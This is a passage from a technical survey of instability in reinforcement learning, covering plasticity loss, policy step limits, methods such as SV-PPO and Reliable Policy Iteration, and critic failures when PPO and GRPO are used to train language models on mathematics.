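Across 15 robot tasks, normalised agents with eight updates per step matched the average score of ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On a simulated dog, ordinary SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalised version learned well with a single update per step. At 32 updates per step, resetting the actor still improved the normalised agent, and resetting the critic as well improved it further.

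### Separating overfitting from diverging values

Resets cannot show whether overfitting or extreme values caused a failure, because they erase both. Nikishin and colleagues report a run in which values diverged and resets fixed the problem. A better experiment would limit the critic's values without erasing what it has learned, and compare its predictions with measured returns on the training data.

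| Measurement or change | Expected if the agent overfits early data | Expected if values diverge |
|---|---|---|
| predictions on the training data | close to the true values | far from them, often beyond the possible maximum |
| normalised features, no resets | little improvement | learning continues |
| resets | improvement | improvement |

By this standard, Hussing and colleagues' results show that diverging values cause much of the failure at high update ratios. The remaining benefit of resets means that other causes may also contribute, such as a poor actor or too little exploration.

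Measuring plasticity alongside the largest predicted value makes the comparison more informative. Bordne and Biedenkapp measured both for SAC on three simulated robots, adding random noise to the agents' observations. On the four-legged robot with strong noise, the values diverged and training never recovered. On a humanoid robot, plasticity fell without a comparable rise in values, and the choice of remedy made less difference. Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence but allowed some plasticity loss, while resets limited both. Combining the two did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping the values stable matters more in these settings than preventing overfitting to early data.

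The two explanations overlap because large values can damage plasticity. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on fixed random targets with a constant added to all of them. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later fitted new targets, even when the new targets were small. A high discount factor has a similar effect. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its values are close to 100, but choosing the wrong action once lowers the return by only 1, so the offset shared by the values dominates the features.

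Earlier divergence may therefore have caused a poor result in the late-checkpoint test. Testing a series of checkpoints can show whether the values diverged before the network lost plasticity. If plasticity falls while the values are still accurate, diverging values are not the original cause.

### Normalisation and simplicial embeddings

More recent work tries to prevent these problems through the architecture, without periodic resets. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) takes this approach for high update ratios, noting that resets cause repeated drops in performance and that it remains unclear why they work.

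 Reported results since then show that such changes can stabilise the values and still lower the return.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) compares SAC critics with and without layer normalisation on a walking robot, at four updates per step. A detector for diverging values flagged 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 normalised ones. But in pairs where it flagged neither run, the normalised agents' final return was about a third of the ordinary agents'.

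In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents without normalisation had the most dormant units and the lowest feature rank across 26 Atari games. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its activations across a batch, left fewer dormant units than layer normalisation. The paper uses these measurements to describe the networks, not to explain the agents' scores.

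Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, restrict the features in a different way. They divide the outputs of a hidden layer into $L$ groups of $V$ numbers and apply a softmax within each group:

$$\tilde z_{\ell,v} = \frac{e^{z_{\ell,v}/\tau}}{\sum_{v'=1}^{V} e^{z_{\ell,v'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, and a low value makes one number in each group dominate. The numbers in each group are positive and add up to 1, so the features can neither grow without limit nor all vanish. This restriction does not guarantee a high rank, because a network could still produce the same features in every state.

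The researchers tested the method on five humanoid robot tasks, with six runs each, using FastTD3, a version of TD3 that collects data from many simulations at once. With embeddings made of two groups of 64 numbers, agents learned faster and reached higher returns. The gains were clear when the actor or both networks used the embeddings, and smaller when only the critic did. On the two tasks where they examined the networks more closely, the actor's feature rank rose and the critic's errors fell.

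Limiting the weights can also help. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PPO for two billion steps on physics puzzles, with a curriculum that chose new puzzles based on the agent's results. On the most complex puzzles, the weights grew most and the feature rank fell most sharply, and clipping the weights substantially raised returns. Adding a critic that predicts probabilities for ranges of values, instead of a single number, gave no consistent further gain. The researchers caution that these results do not prove that growing weights caused the decline.

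### The loop or changing targets in general

Plasticity loss also occurs without any policy. Sokar and colleagues trained networks to classify images and found that dormant units became rarer with fixed labels but more common when they repeatedly shuffled the labels. They then trained DQN on a fixed dataset, so the policy could not affect the data. The table combines their results with Lyle and colleagues' experiment on large targets.

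| Task | Data | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| image classification | fixed | fixed | fewer dormant units |
| image classification | fixed | shuffled repeatedly | more dormant units |
| offline DQN | fixed | bootstrapped | more dormant units |
| offline DQN | fixed | fixed and random | fewer dormant units |
| regression on images | fixed | fixed, with a large constant added | new targets harder to fit |

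Changing targets are therefore enough to cause the problem, even if the data stay the same. Very large targets can cause it even when neither changes.

Plasticity loss also depends on how quickly the task changes. In image classification, Lyle and colleagues found that replacing 1 per cent of the labels at a time did little harm, while replacing all of them at once severely reduced plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. A loop whose values change slowly should therefore reduce plasticity less than one whose values change suddenly.

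Researchers have not agreed on a single mechanism for the loss of learning ability. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory with two causal mechanisms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) emphasises the effective learning rate. If the weights before a normalisation layer double, the output stays the same, but a step of fixed size makes half the relative change to the weights. The paper finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore useful learning. Lyle and colleagues identify several independent mechanisms, including inactive units, growing weights and large targets, so fixing one may leave the others in place.

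The evidence suggests that plasticity loss is a general fault of networks trained on changing or very large targets. The loop contributes by changing the targets in every round, and bootstrapping can make those targets grow. The loop also adds feedback that image classification lacks, because an agent that learns badly collects worse data to learn from.

To measure how much the feedback between a network and its own targets contributes to the loss of plasticity, an experimenter can train a passive copy, as in the tandem experiments, but give it the failing run's recorded targets as well as its batches. If the copy loses as much plasticity as the original, the recorded sequence of batches and targets is enough to cause the loss. If the copy keeps its plasticity across several random initialisations, the original failure depended on the feedback.

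## Choosing how far the policy may move in each round

Even a critic that can still learn is accurate mainly in states for which it has data, and the data come from the current policy or earlier ones. An improvement step can send the agent to states it has not sampled yet, but the step is safe only if the critic's values are accurate there. An algorithm can address this by keeping the next policy close to the current one, or by collecting data where the next policy will go before committing to the change.

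### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, based their analysis on an exact formula for the difference in value between any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$V_{\pi'}(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi'}}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

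Here $A_\pi$ is the advantage, and $d_{\pi'}$ is the new policy's state–action distribution, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. The formula follows from writing each advantage as the average of $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the new policy's return minus $V_\pi(s_0)$.

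The lemma averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. In the two-state problem, let the old policy be the optimal one, which moves from A to B and stays there. Starting in A, it spends only its first step in A, so that state has a weight of 10 per cent. The new policy always stays in A, which raises the weight to 100 per cent. Staying in A has an advantage of −0.8, so the lemma correctly predicts a loss of 0.8/0.1 = 8. With the old policy's state distribution, the predicted loss would be only 0.8.

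Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, add the critic's error to this formula. Let $\hat Q$ be the critic's estimate of $Q_\pi$, and define

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi'}}\left[\hat Q(s,a) - V_\pi(s)\right], \qquad e = \mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi'}}\left|\hat Q(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)\right|$$

$G$ is the estimated advantage of the new policy, and $e$ is the average size of the value error on the new policy's states and actions. The true advantage equals $\hat Q - V_\pi$ plus the correction $Q_\pi - \hat Q$, whose average lies between $-e$ and $e$. Hence

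$$\frac{G - e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V_{\pi'}(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{G + e}{1-\gamma}$$

If the critic overrates staying in A by 0.9, then $G = 0.1$ and $e = 0.9$. The lower bound is −8, which is exactly the loss that occurs.

Training reduces the error on the training distribution $\mu$, not on $d_{\pi'}$. Sandhu and Parr show that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and value errors are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, then $e$ exceeds the training error by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance between $\mu$ and $d_{\pi'}$, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of state–action pairs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.01 can reduce the guaranteed improvement by 200, twice the largest possible value.

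### Small steps

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration keeps this distance small by mixing a share $\alpha$ of the greedy policy $\pi'$ into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'$$

In the two-state problem, mixing in 10 per cent of the policy that stays in A lowers the value of A by about 0.09 instead of 8.

Their bound on the improvement follows from the lemma. The chance that the agent has followed only the old policy for $t$ steps is $(1-\alpha)^t$, and in that case its state has the same distribution as before. Only in the remaining cases can it be somewhere unexpected. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions in the states the old policy visits, and let $m$ be the largest size of this advantage in any single state. Summing over all steps gives

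$$V_{\text{new}} - V_\pi \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where both values are averages over the starting states. For small $\alpha$, the gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the policy whenever $\bar A$ is positive. With rewards between 0 and $R$, Kakade and Langford recommend

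$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2 \bar A}{4R}, \qquad \text{which guarantees a gain of at least} \qquad \frac{(1-\gamma)\bar A^2}{8R}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ with $R = 1$ and $\bar A = 10$, the step is 0.025 per cent and the guaranteed gain is 0.125. Values can reach 100, so progress at this rate would be slow.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any stochastic policy. Their method, TRPO, maximises a surrogate objective, which combines the new policy's action probabilities with the old policy's states and advantages. If the action probabilities in any state change by at most $\alpha$ in total variation, and no advantage exceeds $m$ in size, the true return is at least the surrogate minus

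$$\frac{4\gamma m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 1$, a change of 1 percentage point gives a penalty of about 4, and a change of 10 points gives about 400. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps based on this penalty would be very small. TRPO instead limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over states because a separate limit for every state is impractical. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a bound on how much performance can fall in a step with an average limit. The bound depends on the size of the limit and does not guarantee an improvement.

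PPO imitates TRPO with ordinary gradient steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that a fixed penalty on the KL divergence was not enough, because the right strength varies between problems and during a single run. PPO's clipping cannot stop churn from moving a probability ratio beyond the limits. *Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that PPO often trains stably even though it fails to limit the size of the update, measured by either KL divergence or probability ratios.

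### Guaranteed steps and practical steps

The average advantage cannot exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, so Kakade and Langford's recommended $\alpha$ never exceeds $(1-\gamma)/4$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the policy may therefore change by at most 0.25 per cent in any state.

Practical algorithms move the policy much further than the guarantees allow. According to Sandhu and Parr, TRPO and PPO have average KL divergences of around 0.05 per update. For a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, a divergence of 0.05 corresponds to raising the probability of one action from 50 to about 65 per cent, roughly 60 times the change for which improvement is guaranteed. Muesli favours policies within a total variation distance of 0.46, at which the bound does not guarantee improvement. Scherrer reports that conservative policy iteration works well in practice with a fixed $\alpha$ such as 0.1,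 which is 40 times the limit at $\gamma = 0.99$.

These algorithms violate the theorem's conditions, so the theorem cannot account for their success. The bound assumes that the agent does as badly as possible in every newly reached state, but a critic often generalises well enough to be useful there. Sandhu and Parr point out that when it does, tiny steps waste data and computation. A practical step limit is best treated as a setting to tune, and a run that stays within it can still get worse.

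Small steps also cannot supply missing data. Kakade and Langford demonstrate this using exact gradient ascent with infinitely small steps on a two-state problem. As the policy improved in one state, the other state's share of visits fell from 20 per cent to about one in ten million. Learning in that second state almost stopped, and the average reward plateaued for a long time. Their algorithm assumes that the agent can restart from a broad distribution of states.

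### Averaging errors over rounds

Limiting the step with a KL penalty has another effect. Suppose the new policy maximises the average of $Q_k$ over its actions, minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the old policy. In each state, the solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a|s)\, e^{Q_k(s,a)/\lambda} \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k} Q_j(s,a)\right)$$

if the first policy chose all actions with equal probability. The policy thus ranks actions by the average of all estimates so far. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, used this observation to prove a bound in which errors from different rounds average out instead of accumulating. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the long-run bound for ordinary approximate policy iteration grows with its square.

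For example, suppose one action is truly better by 1 in every round, and each round's estimate of the difference has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A greedy policy based on one estimate chooses the wrong action 31 per cent of the time. If the policy uses the average of 25 estimates, this falls to 0.6 per cent.

An error that is the same in every round does not average out, so the penalty does not help in Young and Sutton's problem where going left always looks better. The penalty also delays corrections. If the critic has overrated an action for 100 rounds, the old estimates keep influencing the policy long after the critic has improved.

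Successive neural critics share weights and much of their replay data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *StaQ* (2025) tested whether averaging the critics still cancels some of the error. It used a weighted average over recent rounds, in which older critics count for less because the algorithm also rewards randomness. As training continued, the largest error of this average became smaller than that of the latest critic. The environments were simple, so the test doesn't establish how much error would cancel in larger ones.

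### Randomness instead of slowness

KL penalties and randomness bonuses both make the improved policy less deterministic, so a gain in stability may come from the randomness rather than from limiting how far the policy moves. *Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated Reinforcement Learning* separates the two explanations using least-squares policy iteration, which fits a linear critic to a fixed dataset in every round.

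The agent had to navigate a U-shaped or an S-shaped room without hitting the walls. It moved at random to collect ten datasets of 50,000 steps for each room. At high discount factors, greedy improvement produced nearly optimal policies from some datasets and useless ones from others. Softmax improvement made the results much more consistent.

The researchers had expected slow change in the policy to stabilise learning, so they began with a very random policy and gradually made it greedier. This always worked about as well as using the final level of randomness from the start. In these tasks, the amount of randomness stabilised learning, and the gradual change added nothing.

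More randomness lowered performance at small discount factors, but raising the discount factor at the same time often restored it. To keep the randomness similar across states, the researchers rescaled each state's action values to have the same mean and spread. Better features removed the instability in the U-shaped room but not in the S-shaped one. The researchers expect deep networks to benefit too, but they tested only linear critics.

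To distinguish the explanations for a failing run, an experimenter can compare three versions of it: one with smaller policy steps, one with a more random policy but the usual step size, and one with both changes. The comparison is clearest on a fixed dataset, because a more random policy also explores more if it collects the data.

### Evaluating longer before the policy changes

Sandhu and Parr take the alternative approach of moving the data toward the next policy. Their algorithm, Stable Value Approximate Policy Iteration, separates the target policy $\pi$, whose values the critic learns, from a behaviour policy $\beta$, which collects the data. Both start out identical, and each round has four steps:

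1. The behaviour policy collects a batch of data.
2. The critic trains toward the values of the target policy. Corrections based on the ratio of $\pi$ to $\beta$ account for the fact that another policy chose the actions.
3. The behaviour policy takes one improvement step using the critic.
4. If the critic's estimates have stabilised, the target policy becomes a copy of the behaviour policy. Otherwise it stays the same.

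While the target policy stays fixed, the behaviour policy moves step by step toward actions to which the critic gives high values, and collects data in the states those actions lead to. The target policy then makes all these changes at once. The method needs no additional episodes or training steps when applied to PPO, and clipping limits only the change from one behaviour policy to the next.

The theorem guarantees an improvement if the estimated advantage is large enough, the critic is accurate on its training data, and the behaviour policy hardly changes in the last round before the update. If this last change is at most $\delta(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the penalty for the remaining mismatch is $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the change would have to be less than 0.00005 per cent to keep the penalty below 1, so this guarantee is also impractical. It improves on conservative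 policy iteration by restricting only the last change, while the target policy can move much further in total.

### The Four Rooms experiment

Sandhu and Parr compared their method with PPO in Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms. The agent starts in the top left room, the goal is in the bottom right, and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The environment is small enough to compute exact values.

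Around round 50, PPO's critic began to overestimate the value of states along the left wall. By round 60, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom left room, so it stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the critic there. The return collapsed near round 80. It later recovered, but only because the agent kept away from the states it could no longer handle. Under the final policy, even when a wrong move took the agent close to the bottom left room, it tried to go back through the top, which is not optimal.

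The new method, SV-PPO, kept its first target policy until round 30 and updated the target only 40 times in 195 rounds. It also overrated some states near the left wall, but fewer of them. It kept visiting the room, soon corrected the errors, and reached the optimal policy.

The training distribution changed about as much between rounds under SV-PPO as under PPO, so SV-PPO's advantage did not come from a closer match between successive distributions. The methods differed more clearly in value error on the next round's states, which rose sharply several times with PPO. The experiment supports longer evaluation as a remedy for this collapse, but it used only one small environment.

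### Results on Atari and Brax

The researchers tested two versions of SV-PPO on 16 Atari games, with five runs each, and on 12 continuous control tasks in the Brax simulator, with 12 runs each. The adaptive version updates the target policy when the average gap between the critic's predictions and their new targets stays below a threshold, or when a time limit runs out. The fixed version updates it every nine rounds on Atari and every eight on Brax.

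On Atari, the adaptive version had a higher average score than PPO in 11 games. At a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, it was significantly better than PPO in six games and significantly worse in none. The fixed version was significantly better in seven. Each target update changed the policy about twice as much as a PPO update in the adaptive version and six times as much in the fixed one. The table shows some of the results, with scores as percentages of PPO's.

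| Game or task | Rounds in which the adaptive version updates its target | Score, adaptive | Score, fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 256 | 787 |
| Phoenix | 61% | 170 | 186 |
| Breakout | 4% | 111 | 107 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 27% | 92 | 90 |
| Bowling | 40% | 77 | 70 |
| HalfCheetah (Brax) | 97% | 100 | 105 |
| Hopper (Brax) | 97% | 99 | 84 |
| Pusher (Brax) | 97% | 100 | 78 |
| Walker2d (Brax) | 97% | 108 | 73 |

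The median gains on Atari were only 4 to 5 per cent, because a few games account for most of the improvement. The fixed interval did about as well as the adaptive rule, so the results are stronger evidence for holding the target policy fixed than for using the adaptive rule to decide when to update it. In Breakout, the time limit triggered most updates. The adaptive version's behaviour policy also changed 30 per cent less per round than PPO's, so smaller steps may have contributed to its gains.

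On Brax, the adaptive version matched PPO, but it updated its target in almost every round, which made it nearly the same algorithm. The fixed version's median score was 97 per cent of PPO's, but it scored much lower than PPO on several robots. Sandhu and Parr suggest that the correction for off-policy data becomes too noisy when policies are nearly deterministic, because a small shift in the policy then changes the probability ratios greatly. This explanation fits Pusher, where PPO's policy had the lowest entropy of all the tasks, but it fits Hopper less well, because the policy there was fairly random.

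Their criterion also cannot detect a critic that has converged to wrong values. Measuring returns from a few saved states, as in the frozen-policy test, would check the critic more directly but require extra episodes.

### Reliable Policy Iteration

Another way to improve evaluation is to make sure that the critic never promises more than the policy can deliver. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, do this with a method called Reliable Policy Iteration. Let $f_k$ be the current estimate of the action values, and let $T_\pi f$ be the result of one exact evaluation backup of $f$ under policy $\pi$. Among all the functions the critic can represent, the method chooses the one farthest from $f_k$ that satisfies

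$$T_{\pi_k} f \;\ge\; f \;\ge\; f_k$$

for every state and action. The next policy is greedy with respect to the result, $f_{k+1}$.

The first inequality makes $f$ a lower bound on the true values, $Q_{\pi_k}$. This is because a backup preserves inequalities, so repeated backups can only raise the estimates as they converge to the true values. The greedy policy takes the best action in each state, so its backup is at least as large as the old policy's. Therefore $f_{k+1}$ also satisfies the condition for the new policy, and the next round always has at least one valid estimate.

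The estimates therefore never fall and never exceed the true values of the current policy. The true values may still drop from one round to the next, but not below the estimates. These guarantees hold for any critic, linear or not, if the first estimate satisfies the condition and the algorithm can compute exact backups and solve the optimisation problem.

The condition is stricter than requiring a lower bound. A follow-up paper, *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025), notes that an estimate below the true values may not satisfy it. In the two-state problem, estimates of 17 for A and 10 for B are both below the true values of 18 and 20, but moving from A to B gives a backup of 9, which is less than A's estimate of 17.

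With a limited critic, this strictness can leave little information in the estimates. In Young and Sutton's cycling problem, states B and E share one value $x$, and C and D share another value $y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition requires $x \le -1 + 0.9y$ at B and $y \le -1 + 0.9x$ at C. Together, these put both values at or below −10, although the true values lie between −0.1 and 3. The best valid estimate is −10 for both, which no longer causes a cycle but also doesn't distinguish left from right. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stagnate in this way, and regard it as a trade-off for avoiding harmful updates.

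They tested the method on an inventory problem with 50 states, 50 actions and a linear critic with random features. It achieved the best average performance, even though the critics of two conservative methods were closer to the true values on average, which fits the bounds on greedy steps. The method also had the best average performance on a 50-state chain with rare rewards, where conservative policy iteration learned very slowly.

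For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues added the condition as a penalty to the critic of DDPG, TD3's predecessor. Over five runs, the average return rose from 200 to 320 on Walker2d and from 565 to 632 on HalfCheetah, with similar results on easier tasks. The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, but a penalty does not guarantee this, and the estimates sometimes exceeded the returns early in training. The average returns are far below the thousands that TD3 reached in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear whether the method helps a strong agent.

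A conservative variant mixes some of the greedy policy into the old one, and calculates how much to mix in using a version of the performance difference lemma that includes the critic's error. It guarantees an improvement over the critic's lower estimate, but not over the old policy's true value. In the inventory problem, its results varied more between runs than the greedy version's.

### Keeping the best policy

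If the policy still gets worse at times, the experimenter can save the best one found so far. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied how to identify that policy. They ran PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks and tested every policy from 500 starting states to determine the true ranking.

They measured how far the current policy had fallen from the best one so far, on a scale where 0 means the current policy is the best and 1 means its return is no better than the average so far. The median ranged from 0.02 on a simple lunar lander to 0.44 on Walker2d. They then compared three ways of choosing a policy: taking the last one, taking the one with the best recent training returns, and testing policies periodically in separate validation episodes. Each validation used five episodes, and all the validations together took about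 20 per cent of the resources used for learning. The table shows how often one choice beat another, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Fall below 0.25 | Fall from 0.25 to 0.75 | Fall above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| validation beats the last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| validation beats training returns | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| training returns beat the last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Training returns were a poor guide because they mixed episodes from several policies and came from the same data as the updates. When the return hardly fell, the last policy was usually good enough and validation was unnecessary.

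Saving the best policy protects the result of the run, but training continues from the latest policy, so the cause of the decline remains. The selected policy's validation score is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the largest of several noisy action values is too high, so its reported return should be measured on new episodes.

### Matching the remedy to the error

The bound by Sandhu and Parr suggests a measurement that helps in choosing how far the policy may move. The experimenter saves the policy before and after an improvement step and collects states with each. From the states in each set, they take the new policy's action once, follow the old policy afterwards, and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. If the error is much larger in the new policy's states, smaller steps or more data from those states should help. If the error is equally large in both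 sets, limiting the change in the state distribution will not remove it.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Cost | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller policy steps | value errors in states the old policy rarely visits | more rounds, and less new data from other states | every small step favours the wrong action |
| KL penalty toward the previous policy | errors that vary between rounds | slow response when the critic improves | the error is the same in every round |
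| a more random improved policy | sudden switches between actions with similar values | lower return if the task needs precise actions | the critic strongly prefers the wrong action |
| holding the target policy while collecting data | value errors in states the next policy will visit | delayed improvement and noisier off-policy targets | policies are nearly deterministic, or the critic settles on wrong values |
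| estimates that stay below the true values | overestimation | estimates that may be far too low, and possible stagnation | the critic can represent few valid estimates |
| keeping the best policy | none, but it limits the loss in the final result | about 20 per cent more computation in the PPO study | the run never reaches a good policy |

Each change should be compared with a control run of the same number of environment steps. Smaller policy steps and longer evaluation both make the policy change more slowly, so they may only delay a collapse. The comparison should therefore continue until the slower policy has changed about as much as the original had when it failed.

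## Diagnosing unstable reinforcement learning of language models

Developers of language models use PPO and related algorithms to improve reasoning. They too limit how far the policy moves in each round, but training still often collapses. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A checking program usually gives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor is usually 1, so a correct answer gets the same reward whatever its length.

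### Evaluation with a critic or a group of answers

PPO trains a critic to predict the final reward from every partial answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the same advantages but limits how much the policy changes in a different way.

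| | Evaluation | Improvement | Data | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | a critic's value for every partial answer | clipped steps, with a separate advantage for each token | answers from the current policy or a slightly older one | critic and policy both train on each batch |
| GRPO | average reward of several answers to the prompt | clipped steps, with one advantage for the whole answer | as PPO | a new average for every group, then one or more policy updates |
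| GSPO | as GRPO | as GRPO, but clips whole answers | as PPO | as GRPO |

Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B and picks each half the time. Method A gives a correct answer half the time it is used and method B never does, so the prompt's true value is 0.25. Suppose also that in a group of four answers, two use each method and one of the A answers is correct. The group's average reward is 0.25, so before dividing by $\sigma_r$, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25.

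The group average is a Monte Carlo evaluation of the current policy in one state, the prompt. It uses no earlier estimate, so a critic's initial bias cannot affect it and errors cannot spread from later states to earlier ones. Training on other prompts cannot directly distort it either. The remaining error is sampling noise, with a standard error of 0.22 for four answers and 0.11 for sixteen.

The group average does not identify which part of an answer was good. In the example, the failed answer with method A has an advantage of −0.25 for every token, including the choice of A. That choice was right, with a true advantage of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An exact critic with $\lambda = 0$ would assign 0.25 to the choice and −0.5 to the mistakes that followed. GRPO still favours method A on average, but it needs more answers to learn this.

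Dividing by $\sigma_r$ also changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of sixteen answers, $\sigma_r$ is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much in the first group. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason.

### Critics that fail on long answers

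In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, its answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the collapse to two errors in the critic.

The first error was present before training began. Practitioners often initialise the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score complete answers and gives lower scores to text that stops earlier. The critic's values therefore rise along an answer even if the chance of success stays the same. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a false rise of 0.001 per token adds up to a false advantage of about 0.02 for tokens far from the end and less for the last few. According to Yuan and colleagues, this made the policy favour early tokens and shorten its answers.

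The second error came from bootstrapping. The final reward has a weight of $\lambda^k$ in the target for a token $k$ steps earlier, which is 0.6 per cent when $\lambda = 0.95$ and $k = 100$. In a long answer, most of the critic's targets therefore consist of its own predictions.

Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on observed rewards while the policy stays frozen. During the main training, the critic uses $\lambda = 1$ and the actor $\lambda = 0.95$. The follow-up, *VAPO* (2025), also adapts the actor's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the answer:

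$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

For an answer of 2,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.99. For a token 100 before the end, this raises the weight of the reward from 0.6 to 37 per cent. For the first token the weight is still about two in a billion, so the early tokens still depend on the critic.

Both studies tested their models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives percentages of correct answers.

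| Method | VC-PPO study | VAPO study |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| the study's full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| without training the critic first | not reported | 11 |
| without separate λ for actor and critic | 29.4 | 33 |
| without adapting λ to length | not applicable | 45 |
| method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

The VC-PPO figure of 29.4 is weak evidence against bootstrapped critic targets. A run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks scored identically on three of four measures, so the two rows probably describe the same setting. In that case, the comparison shows that the actor benefits from some bootstrapping. VAPO's ablation tests the critic's targets more directly, because removing the separate $\lambda$ makes the reward signal decay again. VAPO also adds other changes, such as extra training on correct answers, so its lead over DAPO does not isolate the value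 of a critic.

A critic trained on observed rewards can still be inaccurate. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained critics with $\lambda = 1$ and compared their predictions for partial answers with the success rates of several new continuations of each. This is the frozen-policy test applied to text. The success rates often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's values barely changed.

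They give two reasons. If all $T$ tokens in an answer have the same target $R$, the critic's average loss for predictions $v_t$ with mean $\bar v$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. This alone would not make a critic's predictions wrong if it had unlimited data, because answers that share a beginning can have different rewards, and the best prediction is still the average of those rewards. But a long partial answer rarely occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise. The second reason is that neighbouring states differ by only one token and have similar gradients, so an update to one state's value also moves its neighbours' values.

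Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer reduced its squared error by 36 per cent at 30 per cent of the answer's length, by 11 per cent at 60 per cent, and by 21 per cent at 90 per cent. This training also improved the policy on mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

### Changing the critic and the policy limit separately

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, separated failures of policy evaluation from failures of policy improvement. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached almost full reward. They then changed one component at a time.

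| Limit on the policy | λ | Critic's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | unlimited | collapse |
| DPPO | 1 | unlimited | stable |
| DPPO | 0.99 | unlimited | unstable |
| DPPO | 0.99 | between 0 and 1 | stable |

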